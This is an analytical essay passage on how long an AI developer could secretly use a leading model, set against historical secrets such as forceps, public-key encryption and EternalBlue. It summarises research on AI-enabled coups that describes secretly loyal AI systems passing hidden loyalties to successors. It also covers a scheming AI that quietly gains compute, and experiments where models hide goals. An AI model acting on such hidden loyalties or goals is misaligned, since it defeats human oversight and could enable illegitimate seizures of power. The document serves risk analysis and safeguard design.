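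Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that people can put a technology to use only as fast as they can change their organisations, habits and laws. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They think a large gain in capability needn't bring a similar gain in power.

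These limits apply to a private holder too. Patients in clinical trials would take as long to recover or fall ill as they do now, however good a secret model is at designing medicines. A secret model for managing power stations is no use until a power station's owner trusts it. Secrecy may even slow adoption, since the holder can't show outsiders how well its system works.

The limits are much weaker for trading, software and AI research, which need little from outsiders, and for hacking, which doesn't need the target's consent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give good reason to doubt that a private holder could soon dominate the world's industry, but less reason to doubt that it could steal secrets, make money or build a better model.

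### Taking one country

A holder could gain a great deal of power by taking over the government of one country, without having to outgrow the world. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers how one person or a very small group could do this with AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills like weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

The danger comes partly from exclusive access. In their account, a few people could move from access to control in the following steps:

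1. The small number of frontier developers shrinks further, because training costs rise or a government merges the projects.
2. The leading project automates AI research and pulls away from its rivals.
3. Its chief executive, or the officials who oversee it, restrict the strongest systems to themselves. They might justify this on grounds of security or productivity.
4. They use the systems to develop weapons, hack into military robots and drones, or plan a political campaign that exploits weaknesses in the constitution.
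5. They gain control of enough force to stop the rest of the military from intervening.

The last step may require less force than it seems to. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units out of the fight. AI would also reduce the number of people who have to agree. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or tell a journalist. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that check would disappear. Strikes would also have little effect, and the new ruler could later replace even the people who had helped him or her take power.

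A chief executive might prepare for a coup years in advance. Davidson and his co-authors describe one who replaces employees with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation passes the loyalty on to the successors it builds, and the military eventually buys robots that pass every test but obey the executive during the coup. In small-scale experiments, researchers have already trained AI systems to hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

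According to the paper, all this needs AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. A plotter also could not hack military robots, or use ones built to be secretly loyal, until a government had deployed them. Someone with exclusive access to the AI but no such robots would have to build weapons, which again takes factories, or use the AI as an adviser in an ordinary coup, where human soldiers could still refuse. But a plotter needs far fewer weapons to take one capital city than to conquer the world, and in a country whose leaders already command a large army, persuading a small part of it might be enough.

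Forethought recommends safeguards for each part of this process. It says developers should write rules that forbid their AI systems from assisting a coup, and have several independent groups test whether the systems obey. They should inspect the systems and their training data for secret loyalties, and secure the systems well enough that even senior executives can't get an unrestricted version. They should tell outsiders what their best models can do and how they are using their computing power, and share those capabilities with several independent parties to prevent exclusive access.

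Governments should make these measures a legal duty or a condition of their contracts. They should also buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. The authors advise against merging all AI projects into one unless doing so is necessary to reduce some other risk.

Many of these rules would bind the people best placed to remove them, which is an obvious weakness. The authors accept that a powerful leader could remove them, but note that a chief executive can't abolish government oversight alone. They also think today's leaders have a selfish reason to support the rules, because none of them knows who will be ahead later.

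### Gaining power without a coup

A company with a private lead could also become powerful without breaking any law. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They expect developers to use their strongest systems on AI research first, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most expensive employees. The leading developer would then gain the most and extend its lead. As competition intensified, it might sell less of its best technology and never release some systems outside the company.

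One of their two main scenarios begins when this process becomes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The company gains economic power that no one outside notices and that no government has planned for or knows how to limit. Democratic institutions could then lose their influence slowly, or collapse quickly if somebody used the system against them.

In the other scenario, the company's staff aren't in control either. They use an AI system to automate research without knowing that it is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. The system gains access to more computers and helps build its successors. The system, rather than the company, would benefit from what appeared to be the company's private advantage.

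Stix and colleagues propose five kinds of protection. Developers would test a system for scheming before using it internally, and would decide which employees could use it and for what. A special board and a monitoring team would oversee this use. Developers would also give selected government agencies a confidential description of each system, and would plan with governments for emergencies. Stix and colleagues suggest that a government could offer better security or help with energy supplies in return for the information. A developer short of electricity might well accept, but one trying to hide its lead would probably decline.

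### Whether a developer could keep it secret

A developer has several reasons to hide a rapid acceleration in its AI progress. Rivals who heard about it might try harder to catch up. The developer's own government might take it over, or the public might demand that it stop. A country that believed its enemy was about to gain a decisive advantage would have a reason to spy on the project, sabotage it or even go to war.

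The most common objection is that too many people would know. Building a frontier model takes a large staff, and by late 2026 more than two dozen people had talked to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. But if AI systems did most of the research, a company would need fewer people. A handful of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers that can't meet journalists and whose memories the company can erase. The company could also divide its remaining employees into teams that knew little about each other's work, and use AI to monitor their computers. An employee who spoke out might struggle to convince anyone, since people in the industry make extraordinary claims about AI all the time.

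The damage from a leak depends on what gets out. Rivals may be encouraged to learn from a news story that a stronger model exists, but they couldn't build one from that alone. Details of the training method would help them much more. With stolen weights and enough chips, a rival could run the model itself, and the developer would lose exclusive use of it.

The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are visible in satellite pictures. However, a picture can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or doing secret research. Most of the construction would also happen before the acceleration began. Outsiders might notice that a company had far more chips than its public products seemed to need, but to be sure, they would have to know how much computing power each product used.

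The developer would also need money. Besides selling weaker models, it could charge a few trading firms a high price to use a limited version of the strong one. Government funding would also meet this need, but some officials would then know about the project and might want to control it.

Competition is harder to get around. If a model slightly behind the best can do most of the same work for much less money, the best one may earn its owner little extra. Secrecy also can't stop rivals from reaching the same breakthrough independently. A developer could therefore plausibly hide an acceleration for a few months, but hiding it for several years would be much harder. If progress were fast enough, a few months might be all the developer needed.

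People outside an AI developer would eventually notice its progress. If the developer released a new model every four months while capability inside the company doubled every month, each release would be 16 times as capable as the one before. Customers would see sudden jumps, even though staff had seen fast, steady progress.

### What everyone else has by then

Old capabilities can spread quickly while the same few developers stay ahead. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to any given level of capability, so more developers can afford to reach that level (the "access effect"). They also let every developer do more with the money it already spends (the "performance effect"), so the developers with the most money can be the first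 to reach levels nobody has reached before.

Suppose a developer trains a model for $8 billion today, and the cost of training an equally capable model halves every year. A second developer with $1 billion can match that model three years from now. By then, however, the first developer's $8 billion buys eight times as much effective training as it does today, so the second developer is still behind.

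A large developer could therefore lose each advantage after a while but always have a new one to use privately. This pattern would end if more capability stopped being useful. For instance, if a widely available model could already find every flaw in a program, a better private model would find nothing more. The pattern would also end if the largest developer ran out of money or a smaller one had a better idea.

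Other people can also use the time before a capability becomes widely available as an adaptation buffer, a period in which to prepare for it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments and companies should use the time this way. She thinks trying to stop a dangerous capability from ever spreading is unlikely to work, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.

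Software companies and governments can prepare properly only if they know that the capability exists. Halden, the imaginary company, used its model secretly for a year before selling it, so they lost a year to prepare. Halden could have given them that year by warning them confidentially at the start, though more people would then have known that such a model was possible.

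## Past discoveries that were used in private before they spread

Halden and its secret year are imaginary, but a family of surgeons, a mathematician who traded options, and intelligence agencies in Britain and the United States kept real discoveries to themselves for far longer. Some made a lot of money or read their enemies' messages, while one agency gained almost nothing from a discovery that was later used to secure online shopping.

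### A family trade and a trading formula

The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and physicians in London, kept obstetric forceps secret for about a century. The forceps are a pair of curved blades that grip a baby's head so that a surgeon can deliver the child when labour has stalled. Historians usually credit the invention to Peter Chamberlen the elder, who died in 1631, but the earliest evidence that anyone in the family had the forceps dates from about 1630 and concerns his nephew, also named Peter. The Chamberlens took the instrument to births in a gilded box so large that two people had to carry it, and they blindfolded the mother.

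The secret helped the Chamberlens win rich patients and posts at court. They also tried to sell it. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* includes a letter reporting that a later occupant of the nephew's old house in Essex found two bags of instruments under a trapdoor. With them was a petition in which the nephew hinted that he would tell the House of Commons his method for a sum of money. In 1670 his son Hugh offered the secret to François Mauriceau, a leading obstetrician in Paris. Mauriceau tested him on a woman with a badly deformed pelvis. Hugh couldn't deliver the child, the woman died, and Mauriceau didn't buy the secret. Arrow described this difficulty with selling secrets.

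According to Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, Edmund Chapman published the first description of the forceps in 1733 and added a drawing in 1735. William Giffard had already used forceps at a birth on 20 April 1726, so people outside the family had them at least seven years before anyone could read about them. The secret can't have lasted the nearly two centuries that some accounts claim, because the supposed inventor was about nine when his family fled to England in 1569, 164 years before Chapman's book came out.

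Edward Thorp, an American mathematician, says he found a formula for valuing options in 1967. An option gives its owner the right to buy a share later at an agreed price, and nobody published a sound way of calculating what that right was worth until 1973. Thorp kept his formula secret and used it to trade for himself and later for the investors in a fund he started in 1969. He looked for options and similar securities at the wrong price, and took an opposite position in the shares to cancel most of the risk.

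In 1967 Thorp and Sheen Kassouf published *Beat the Market*, which explained this kind of trading but used a rougher method of valuation. Thorp disclosed a useful part of what he knew and kept the best part, much as Anton and Yao's theory would predict. But the book also helped end his lead, because Fischer Black and Myron Scholes used one of its ideas when they derived the formula themselves. They published it in 1973.

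Thorp's fund earned about 15 per cent a year after fees between 1969 and 1988, while the American stock market returned about 10 per cent. Most of those years came after 1973, when Black and Scholes published the option-pricing formula that Thorp had been using in secret, so the formula's secrecy can't explain the whole result. The evidence that he had it by 1967 is also mainly his own account.

### Two secrets about codes

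Two people who want to exchange coded messages normally have to share a secret key first. By the 1960s, armed forces were struggling to deliver enough keys. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own, thought of a way to avoid sharing a secret key. Singh explains it with padlocks in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. If Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office, anyone can lock a message in a box and send it to him, but only Bob has the key to open it.

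Ellis still needed a mathematical padlock. As he recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he proved in a secret report of January 1970 that one could exist, but he couldn't find a practical version. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in a single evening, within six weeks of joining the agency. He noticed that two large primes are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Cocks wrote this up on 20 November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, reported a different method two months later.

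GCHQ told its allies about its discovery of public-key encryption but made almost no use of it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks explained that the method would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. Its purpose was to save money on delivering keys, and GCHQ correctly judged it too expensive at the time.

Meanwhile two Americans, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, presented the same general idea at a conference in June 1976. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history for America's National Security Agency (NSA), describes the agencies' reactions. In July Ellis wrote that the two men had little idea how to make it work. Diffie and Hellman had a practical method a month later. On 15 October an NSA official recorded that the secret was out. Researchers at MIT reached essentially the same method as Cocks in April 1977.

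GCHQ continued to hide its own part until 18 December 1997, a month after Ellis's death. Singh says it was about to claim credit in 1987 but became more cautious after a retired intelligence officer published embarrassing memoirs. The secret lasted 24 years from Cocks's report, but his method gave GCHQ a lead of less than three and a half years.

In the early 1970s, IBM was designing an encryption system that became an American national standard, the Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 its team knew of a powerful way to attack such systems, now called differential cryptanalysis. The method was useful immediately, and IBM kept it secret. Coppersmith (1994), who helped design the system, describes this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

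The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. When the system mixes the secret key into the messages, it changes both in the same way, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. Some differences then appear in the results more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs these patterns reveal the key. IBM designed its system to weaken the patterns, and by a later estimate an attacker would need about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, far too many to be practical.

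IBM published the whole system but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, it decided that publishing them would reveal the attack and weaken America's advantage over other countries. Coppersmith says the secrecy concealed a strength in the design, though many people suspected a deliberate weakness.

Outsiders published the technique in 1990. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them of IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before their book went to the publisher. IBM's customers got a stronger system. Coppersmith doesn't say whether the NSA used the technique to read foreign messages, which would have been a larger gain.

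### A bomb and a hacking tool

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and used two against Japan the following month. After Hiroshima everyone knew that such bombs existed, but no other country could make one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. An actor can therefore have exclusive use of a capability even when others know it exists.

The United States gained less from its nuclear monopoly after the war than one might expect. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. The Soviet Union still took control of much of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. American officials also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Soviet scientists had help from spies inside the American project, including the physicist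 Klaus Fuchs, and their first bomb closely followed an American design. But the stolen information would have been of little use without the Soviet Union's own large programme.

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In 2017, former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years and that it had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence. To keep using it, the NSA had to keep the flaw secret from Microsoft, which left ordinary Americans' computers vulnerable too.

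The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. On 12 May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Many owners hadn't installed the patch. The NSA's lead may have ended before the leak. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used related NSA tools by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them.

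### How long the leads lasted

The table counts from the earliest date on which the holder had a working version, whether or not it used it.

| Discovery | Holder | Start | End | Length | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric forceps | Chamberlen family | About 1630, perhaps earlier | 1726–1733 | About a century | Other practitioners got the instrument and described it |
| Public-key encryption, Cocks's method | GCHQ and its allies | 20 November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | Independent discovery |
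| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years | Independent discovery |
| Option-pricing formula | Edward Thorp | 1967 | 1973 | About 6 years | Independent discovery, helped by Thorp's book |
| Atomic bomb | United States | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | A rival programme, helped by spies |
| EternalBlue | NSA | 2012 or earlier | 14 April 2017 | More than 5 years | Theft and publication |

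All of these leads would be long enough for the profitable private use in the earlier worked example, where rivals needed eight months to catch up. All but the forceps lead lasted between 3 and 16 years, somewhat longer than the few months to a few years that Bostrom considered typical of technology races.

The best plan in that example is to start selling just before rivals catch up, but that requires predicting when they will, and even experts have got such predictions wrong. Ellis dismissed Diffie and Hellman a month before they succeeded, and the CIA's best guess was almost four years too late.

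### Leads in ordinary industries

Six famous cases can't show how long a lead normally lasts. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries how soon their rivals learned what they were doing. On average, rivals knew of a decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Processes took somewhat longer to leak than products, which makes sense because customers can take a product apart but seldom see the factory.

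Employees carried information to new jobs and talked to engineers at other firms. Suppliers and customers also passed it on. These everyday events don't require a spy or a whistleblower.

A rival that knows how something works may still need years to make it. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001), Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort measured the time between a product's first sale and the arrival of competitors for 46 major new products. The average fell from almost 33 years for products introduced around the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for those introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute much of the fall to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between firms.

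The trend suggests that the Chamberlens' century of secrecy is a poor guide to the present. However, these products were on sale throughout the interval, so rivals could buy and study them. A company that used an invention only internally might have kept its lead for longer.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied secrets more like EternalBlue in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report for the research organisation RAND. They obtained data on more than 200 hacking tools from a private group that found software flaws and kept them secret. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter stayed secret for less than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted how long a flaw would stay secret.

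They also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a given stock of secret flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,000 flaws in widely used software and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent are independently rediscovered within a year. The two studies counted different things, and a private group may specialise in flaws that other people are unlikely to find. Both studies also cover a period when people did most of the searching. If many companies have AI systems that are good at finding flaws, a flaw should stay secret for less time.

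### The chance that somebody talks

People often dismiss the idea of a large secret project by saying that someone would have talked. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, turned this into a formula to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that any leak from an insider exposes the secret. If N people know it and each has a chance p of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is

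φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the expected number of exposures a year. The chance that the secret comes out within t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person leaks a secret in a given year, from three real scandals. They were PRISM, the NSA's mass collection of internet data, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. PRISM, with up to 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest rate, about 4.09 leaks per million people a year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave the highest, 245 per million.

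Suppose 2,000 employees of an AI developer know about a secret model for one year. At the lowest rate, φ is about 0.0081 and the chance of a leak, L, is about 0.8 per cent. At the highest rate, φ is about 0.387 and L is about 32 per cent. Which rate applies depends on which scandal the company resembles.

Because φ can't exceed 1, the formula also caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, even if a billion people know the secret. If people leak independently, the chance of a leak within a year is φ. For the 2,000 employees, using φ instead makes no difference at the low rate, but at the high rate it raises the chance from 32 to 39 per cent.

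Readers found a different error within days. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), they criticised how the formula handled risks that change over time. Grimes had used it for groups that shrink as members die, and his graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out rising and then falling, which is impossible because a secret can't become unexposed. In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced φt with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk from each moment. The original paper said that the risk for a single event would exceed 5 per cent with about 650 participants whose average age was 40. The *Correction* raised this to 1,328 participants, within ten years. The formula for a group of constant size stayed the same, so the calculation for 2,000 employees isn't affected.

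The leak rates are a bigger problem than the formula. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that Grimes counted nearly everyone at an agency as if they knew its secret. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, its leak rate would have been 100 times higher. At that rate, Grimes's formula gives the 2,000 employees about a 43 per cent chance of exposure. Grimes says he used large headcounts to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. That was reasonable for his purpose, but estimating how well an AI company can keep a secret requires a realistic rate.

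Hagen also points out that a leak often changes nothing. An AT&T technician described the NSA's access to internet traffic in 2006, and agency employees also raised concerns before Snowden, but most people took little notice until he provided documents. A leak can also come too late to matter. If Halden uses its model to win a government licence before an employee talks, the leak won't take the licence away.

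AI companies probably have a higher leak rate than these agencies because their staff can take ideas to a competitor for higher pay, as Mansfield's engineers did, and don't normally risk prison for talking to a journalist. More than two dozen people described unreleased models to Axios. If 10,000 employees knew about those models, and all the conversations took place within a year, the rate would be about 2,400 per million, roughly ten times Grimes's highest. The 10,000 is only for illustration, and people who talk to the same reporter may encourage one another. Even so, relying on the 0.8 per cent figure would be unwise.

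But Grimes's formula counts all leaks equally. More than 100,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb, most without knowing what they were making, and the public didn't learn of it until Hiroshima. But by then the Soviet government had been getting information from inside the project for years. The interviews with Axios gave rivals no comparable information.

### The secrets nobody knows about

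Historians can study only the secrets that came out. The public knows that IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s because IBM's team eventually said so. If they had said nothing, Biham and Shamir would look like its first discoverers. Singh gives the older example of Charles Babbage, the Victorian computer pioneer, who broke a famous cipher but got no credit, apparently because the British government wanted to read enemy messages during the Crimean War. There may be many similar secrets that nobody has revealed, and some inventions are still under government secrecy orders.

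Secrets that never came out could make private use look rarer and shorter than it really is. The choice of which known cases to retell makes it look more common and longer. People enjoy the story of the gilded box, but a history book is unlikely to mention a company that hid a better glue for eight months. People also tend to forget discoverers who didn't try to keep a secret. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, submitted a paper before the end of the year and declined to patent them. Doctors were using X-rays within months.

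The six cases therefore show that people can use a discovery privately for years, but not how often they do. They also come disproportionately from code-breaking and espionage, where the work requires secrecy. Ellis remarks that most scientists want to be the first to publish, whereas cryptography is most valuable when opponents know as little as possible. An AI developer that sells to the public doesn't have the same habit of secrecy, though it might develop one if its best model became more valuable as a secret than as a product.

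### How far the cases resemble AI

Stolen weights, like EternalBlue, are useful as soon as the thief has computers to run them, whereas the Soviet Union needed years to turn stolen bomb designs into a bomb. Training a model is more like building the bomb, because it takes costly equipment and a large organisation. The ideas behind the training may be more like Cocks's method, which one person can understand and explain to a colleague in an afternoon.

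Several of these secrets were easier to keep because few people knew them. Coppersmith names ten people on IBM's team, including himself, and Thorp found his formula without a team. A frontier developer employs thousands of people, but only a few of them may understand the most important advance. The rest might know that the new model is better but be unable to tell a rival how to build it. This protects a training method more than it protects the weights, which one person with the right access could steal.

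People could see the towns that the atomic bomb project built for its workers without knowing their purpose, as with today's data centres. But in 1945 the project had no competitors a few months behind with nearly the same equipment. Today's AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read many of the same papers and work on the same problems, so public-key encryption is probably a better comparison than forceps. Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of only a few years once several capable groups wanted a solution, and AI research moves faster than cryptography did in the 1970s.

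Using their forceps for a hundred years didn't make the Chamberlens any better at inventing instruments, so anyone who obtained a pair had caught up. Someone who obtained a secret AI model would still be behind if it had already helped to build its successor.

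## Past technologies that were stopped or held back

Stopping a technology requires far more people to hold back than keeping it private does. The Chamberlens could keep forceps to themselves without anyone's permission. To keep anyone from using forceps, London's doctors would have had to stop every surgeon and instrument maker who might think of the idea, in every country, for as long as women had difficult births. Scientists, companies and governments have all tried to stop technologies, with mixed results.

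### One optimist is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who want only what is best for the world. Each can do something that would affect everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus, and each estimates, with some error, whether going ahead would do more good than harm. If going ahead would be harmful, most of them will hold back, but the one with the most optimistic estimate may not. With more actors, the highest estimate is likely to be further above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

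Let V be the true value of going ahead, which is negative if it does harm. Each of N actors sees V plus a random error, and F(x) is the chance that the error is below x. The chance that any one actor wrongly thinks going ahead is good is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors and 82 per cent with ten.

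The same arithmetic gave the 59 per cent chance that five hypothetical developers would all hold back if each had a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If each had an 80 per cent chance, the figure would be 33 per cent.

Developers also have selfish reasons to go ahead, which the model leaves out. If each of five actors got a private benefit of 0.5 on top of whatever it thinks the world would gain, and V stayed at −1, the chance that all five hold back would fall from 42 per cent to 16 per cent.

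An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it by being more cautious. If the average project is neither good nor bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only when their estimate of a project's value is at least 1, rather than merely above 0. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, also objects to treating the curse as a flaw in every kind of agent. But only actors who care about the common good have a reason to make this correction, which excludes companies that mainly want profit.

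### What a shared rule changes

All these figures depend on the actors deciding separately. If one inspectorate has a 90 per cent chance of stopping all five developers at once, the chance that nobody goes ahead is 90 per cent instead of 59 per cent.

A majority vote also helps. In the model with five altruistic actors and V at −1, somebody goes ahead 58 per cent of the time if each decides alone. Under a majority vote, at least three of them have to make the same mistake, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. But if one of the five ignores the vote and goes ahead whenever it likes the idea, the overall chance rises to about 17 per cent.

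National laws don't fully solve the problem, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it. If 20 companies are spread across four countries, national laws reduce 20 separate decisions to four, which helps, but the four governments may also want the technology for themselves.

Bostrom and colleagues advise deferring to the group, but they admit it isn't clear that following this advice would have made history go better. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with the same access presumably wouldn't have approved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against their advice. The objection matters for deciding whether people ought to hold back, but someone who breaks the rule defeats prevention whether their motives are benevolent or selfish.

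### Scientists who agreed to wait

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from cancer viruses into bacteria that can live in people. Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on conditions for restarting the work.

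The pause lasted about seven months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their scientists mostly knew one another, and they depended on public funding that they might lose if they broke the rules. Above all, nobody had to give up the technology. A laboratory that obeyed the pause lost a few months, and so did its competitors. By 1978, Genentech and its academic partners had bacteria that made human insulin.

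Human cloning may be a better example of a technology that was stopped for good. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned creating cloned babies. In 2002, a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced one but never offered proof. Nobody has verified a human clone, although Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018.

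It's hard to know how much of this is due to the bans. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so anyone trying the same with people would have expected many failed pregnancies and perhaps sick children. Few people want a clone, ordinary fertility treatment gives most would-be parents what they need, and no company or army would gain much from a cloned baby.

Scientists also tried to hold back heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to use the method to start a pregnancy before safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed to its use. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later.

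Several foreign scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans or the pregnancy but hadn't spoken out publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and nobody else is known to have done the same since. The punishment may have helped restore the agreement after this failure.

He wanted to be known as the first, so he had to announce what he had done. But a developer that broke an agreement on AI could profit from its model without telling anyone.

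### A treaty and its secret breach

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It didn't set up inspections to check that they complied. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines.

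In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspecting for violations would have been difficult because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

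The United States had given up its germ weapons before the treaty, so the treaty left the Soviet Union with a capability its main rival no longer had. A ban that most countries obey can therefore make cheating more valuable. If Halden's rivals all stopped their research under a treaty and Halden secretly carried on, its fourteen-month lead could last until somebody found out.

But the Soviet Union doesn't seem to have gained much. As far as anyone knows, it never used these weapons in a war. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, so the weapons were mainly useful as a threat, and a country can't threaten others with weapons it claims not to have. A secret AI model would be useful every day for research, trading or spying, without its holder having to admit that it existed.

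### Inventions that companies shelved

A company can also hold back its own invention. In the early 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, built a telephone answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark, who studied the company's records, found that managers stopped the work because they feared people would use the telephone less if someone might be recording them.

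AT&T could do this because it controlled most of the American telephone system and could forbid customers to attach other companies' devices. It couldn't stop engineers in Germany, where the company AEG showed a tape recorder to the public in 1935. After the Second World War, Americans brought German machines home and developed them further. AT&T delayed magnetic recording in the United States, perhaps by a decade, but didn't prevent it.

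A company can also buy somebody else's invention and shut it down. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examined more than 16,000 drug projects for evidence of this. Among the projects that larger companies had bought, it compared those where the buyer already had a drug for the same market that worked in the same way with those where the buyer didn't.

Buyers with a competing drug were 23.4 per cent less likely than other buyers to continue developing the project, and the difference was greatest where they faced little other competition. If some of the buyers with competing drugs always stopped the project and the rest behaved like other buyers, this difference implies that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of all the acquisitions studied were killer acquisitions, meaning purchases made to stop a project.

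This estimate of motive is based on a statistical pattern, so some of those buyers may simply have lost interest. It fits Arrow's argument that a monopolist gains less from a new product that would replace its old one. But by the same estimate, more than nine in ten purchases had some other purpose. And when a buyer does kill a project, it suppresses one version of a treatment, but patients can still get the competing drug it already sells.

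A leading AI developer might buy a rival and withdraw its model from sale for similar reasons. But it would be unlikely to delete a model better than its own, because its staff could use the model to work more productively without the company losing customers.

### Secret patents

When an American applies for a patent, officials check whether publishing the invention might endanger national security. If a defence agency thinks it would, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the patent office to issue a secrecy order. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), officials compare applications with a classified list of sensitive subjects. The 1971 version, which is public, included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

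While the order lasts, the inventor can't get the patent or tell anyone about the invention. Anyone else who knows about it must also stay silent. Breaking the order can lead to a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime the government must renew an order every year to keep it in force, but it can do so any number of times.

The mildest secrecy orders forbid only export and let the owner disclose the invention for legitimate business, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Of the 356 new orders in the 2024 financial year, 145 were defence orders of this type.

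At the end of that year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office lifted only 40 during the year. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a much weaker source, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025. Most orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Private inventors received an average of only 15 new orders a year over the five years to 2024, and none in 2024.

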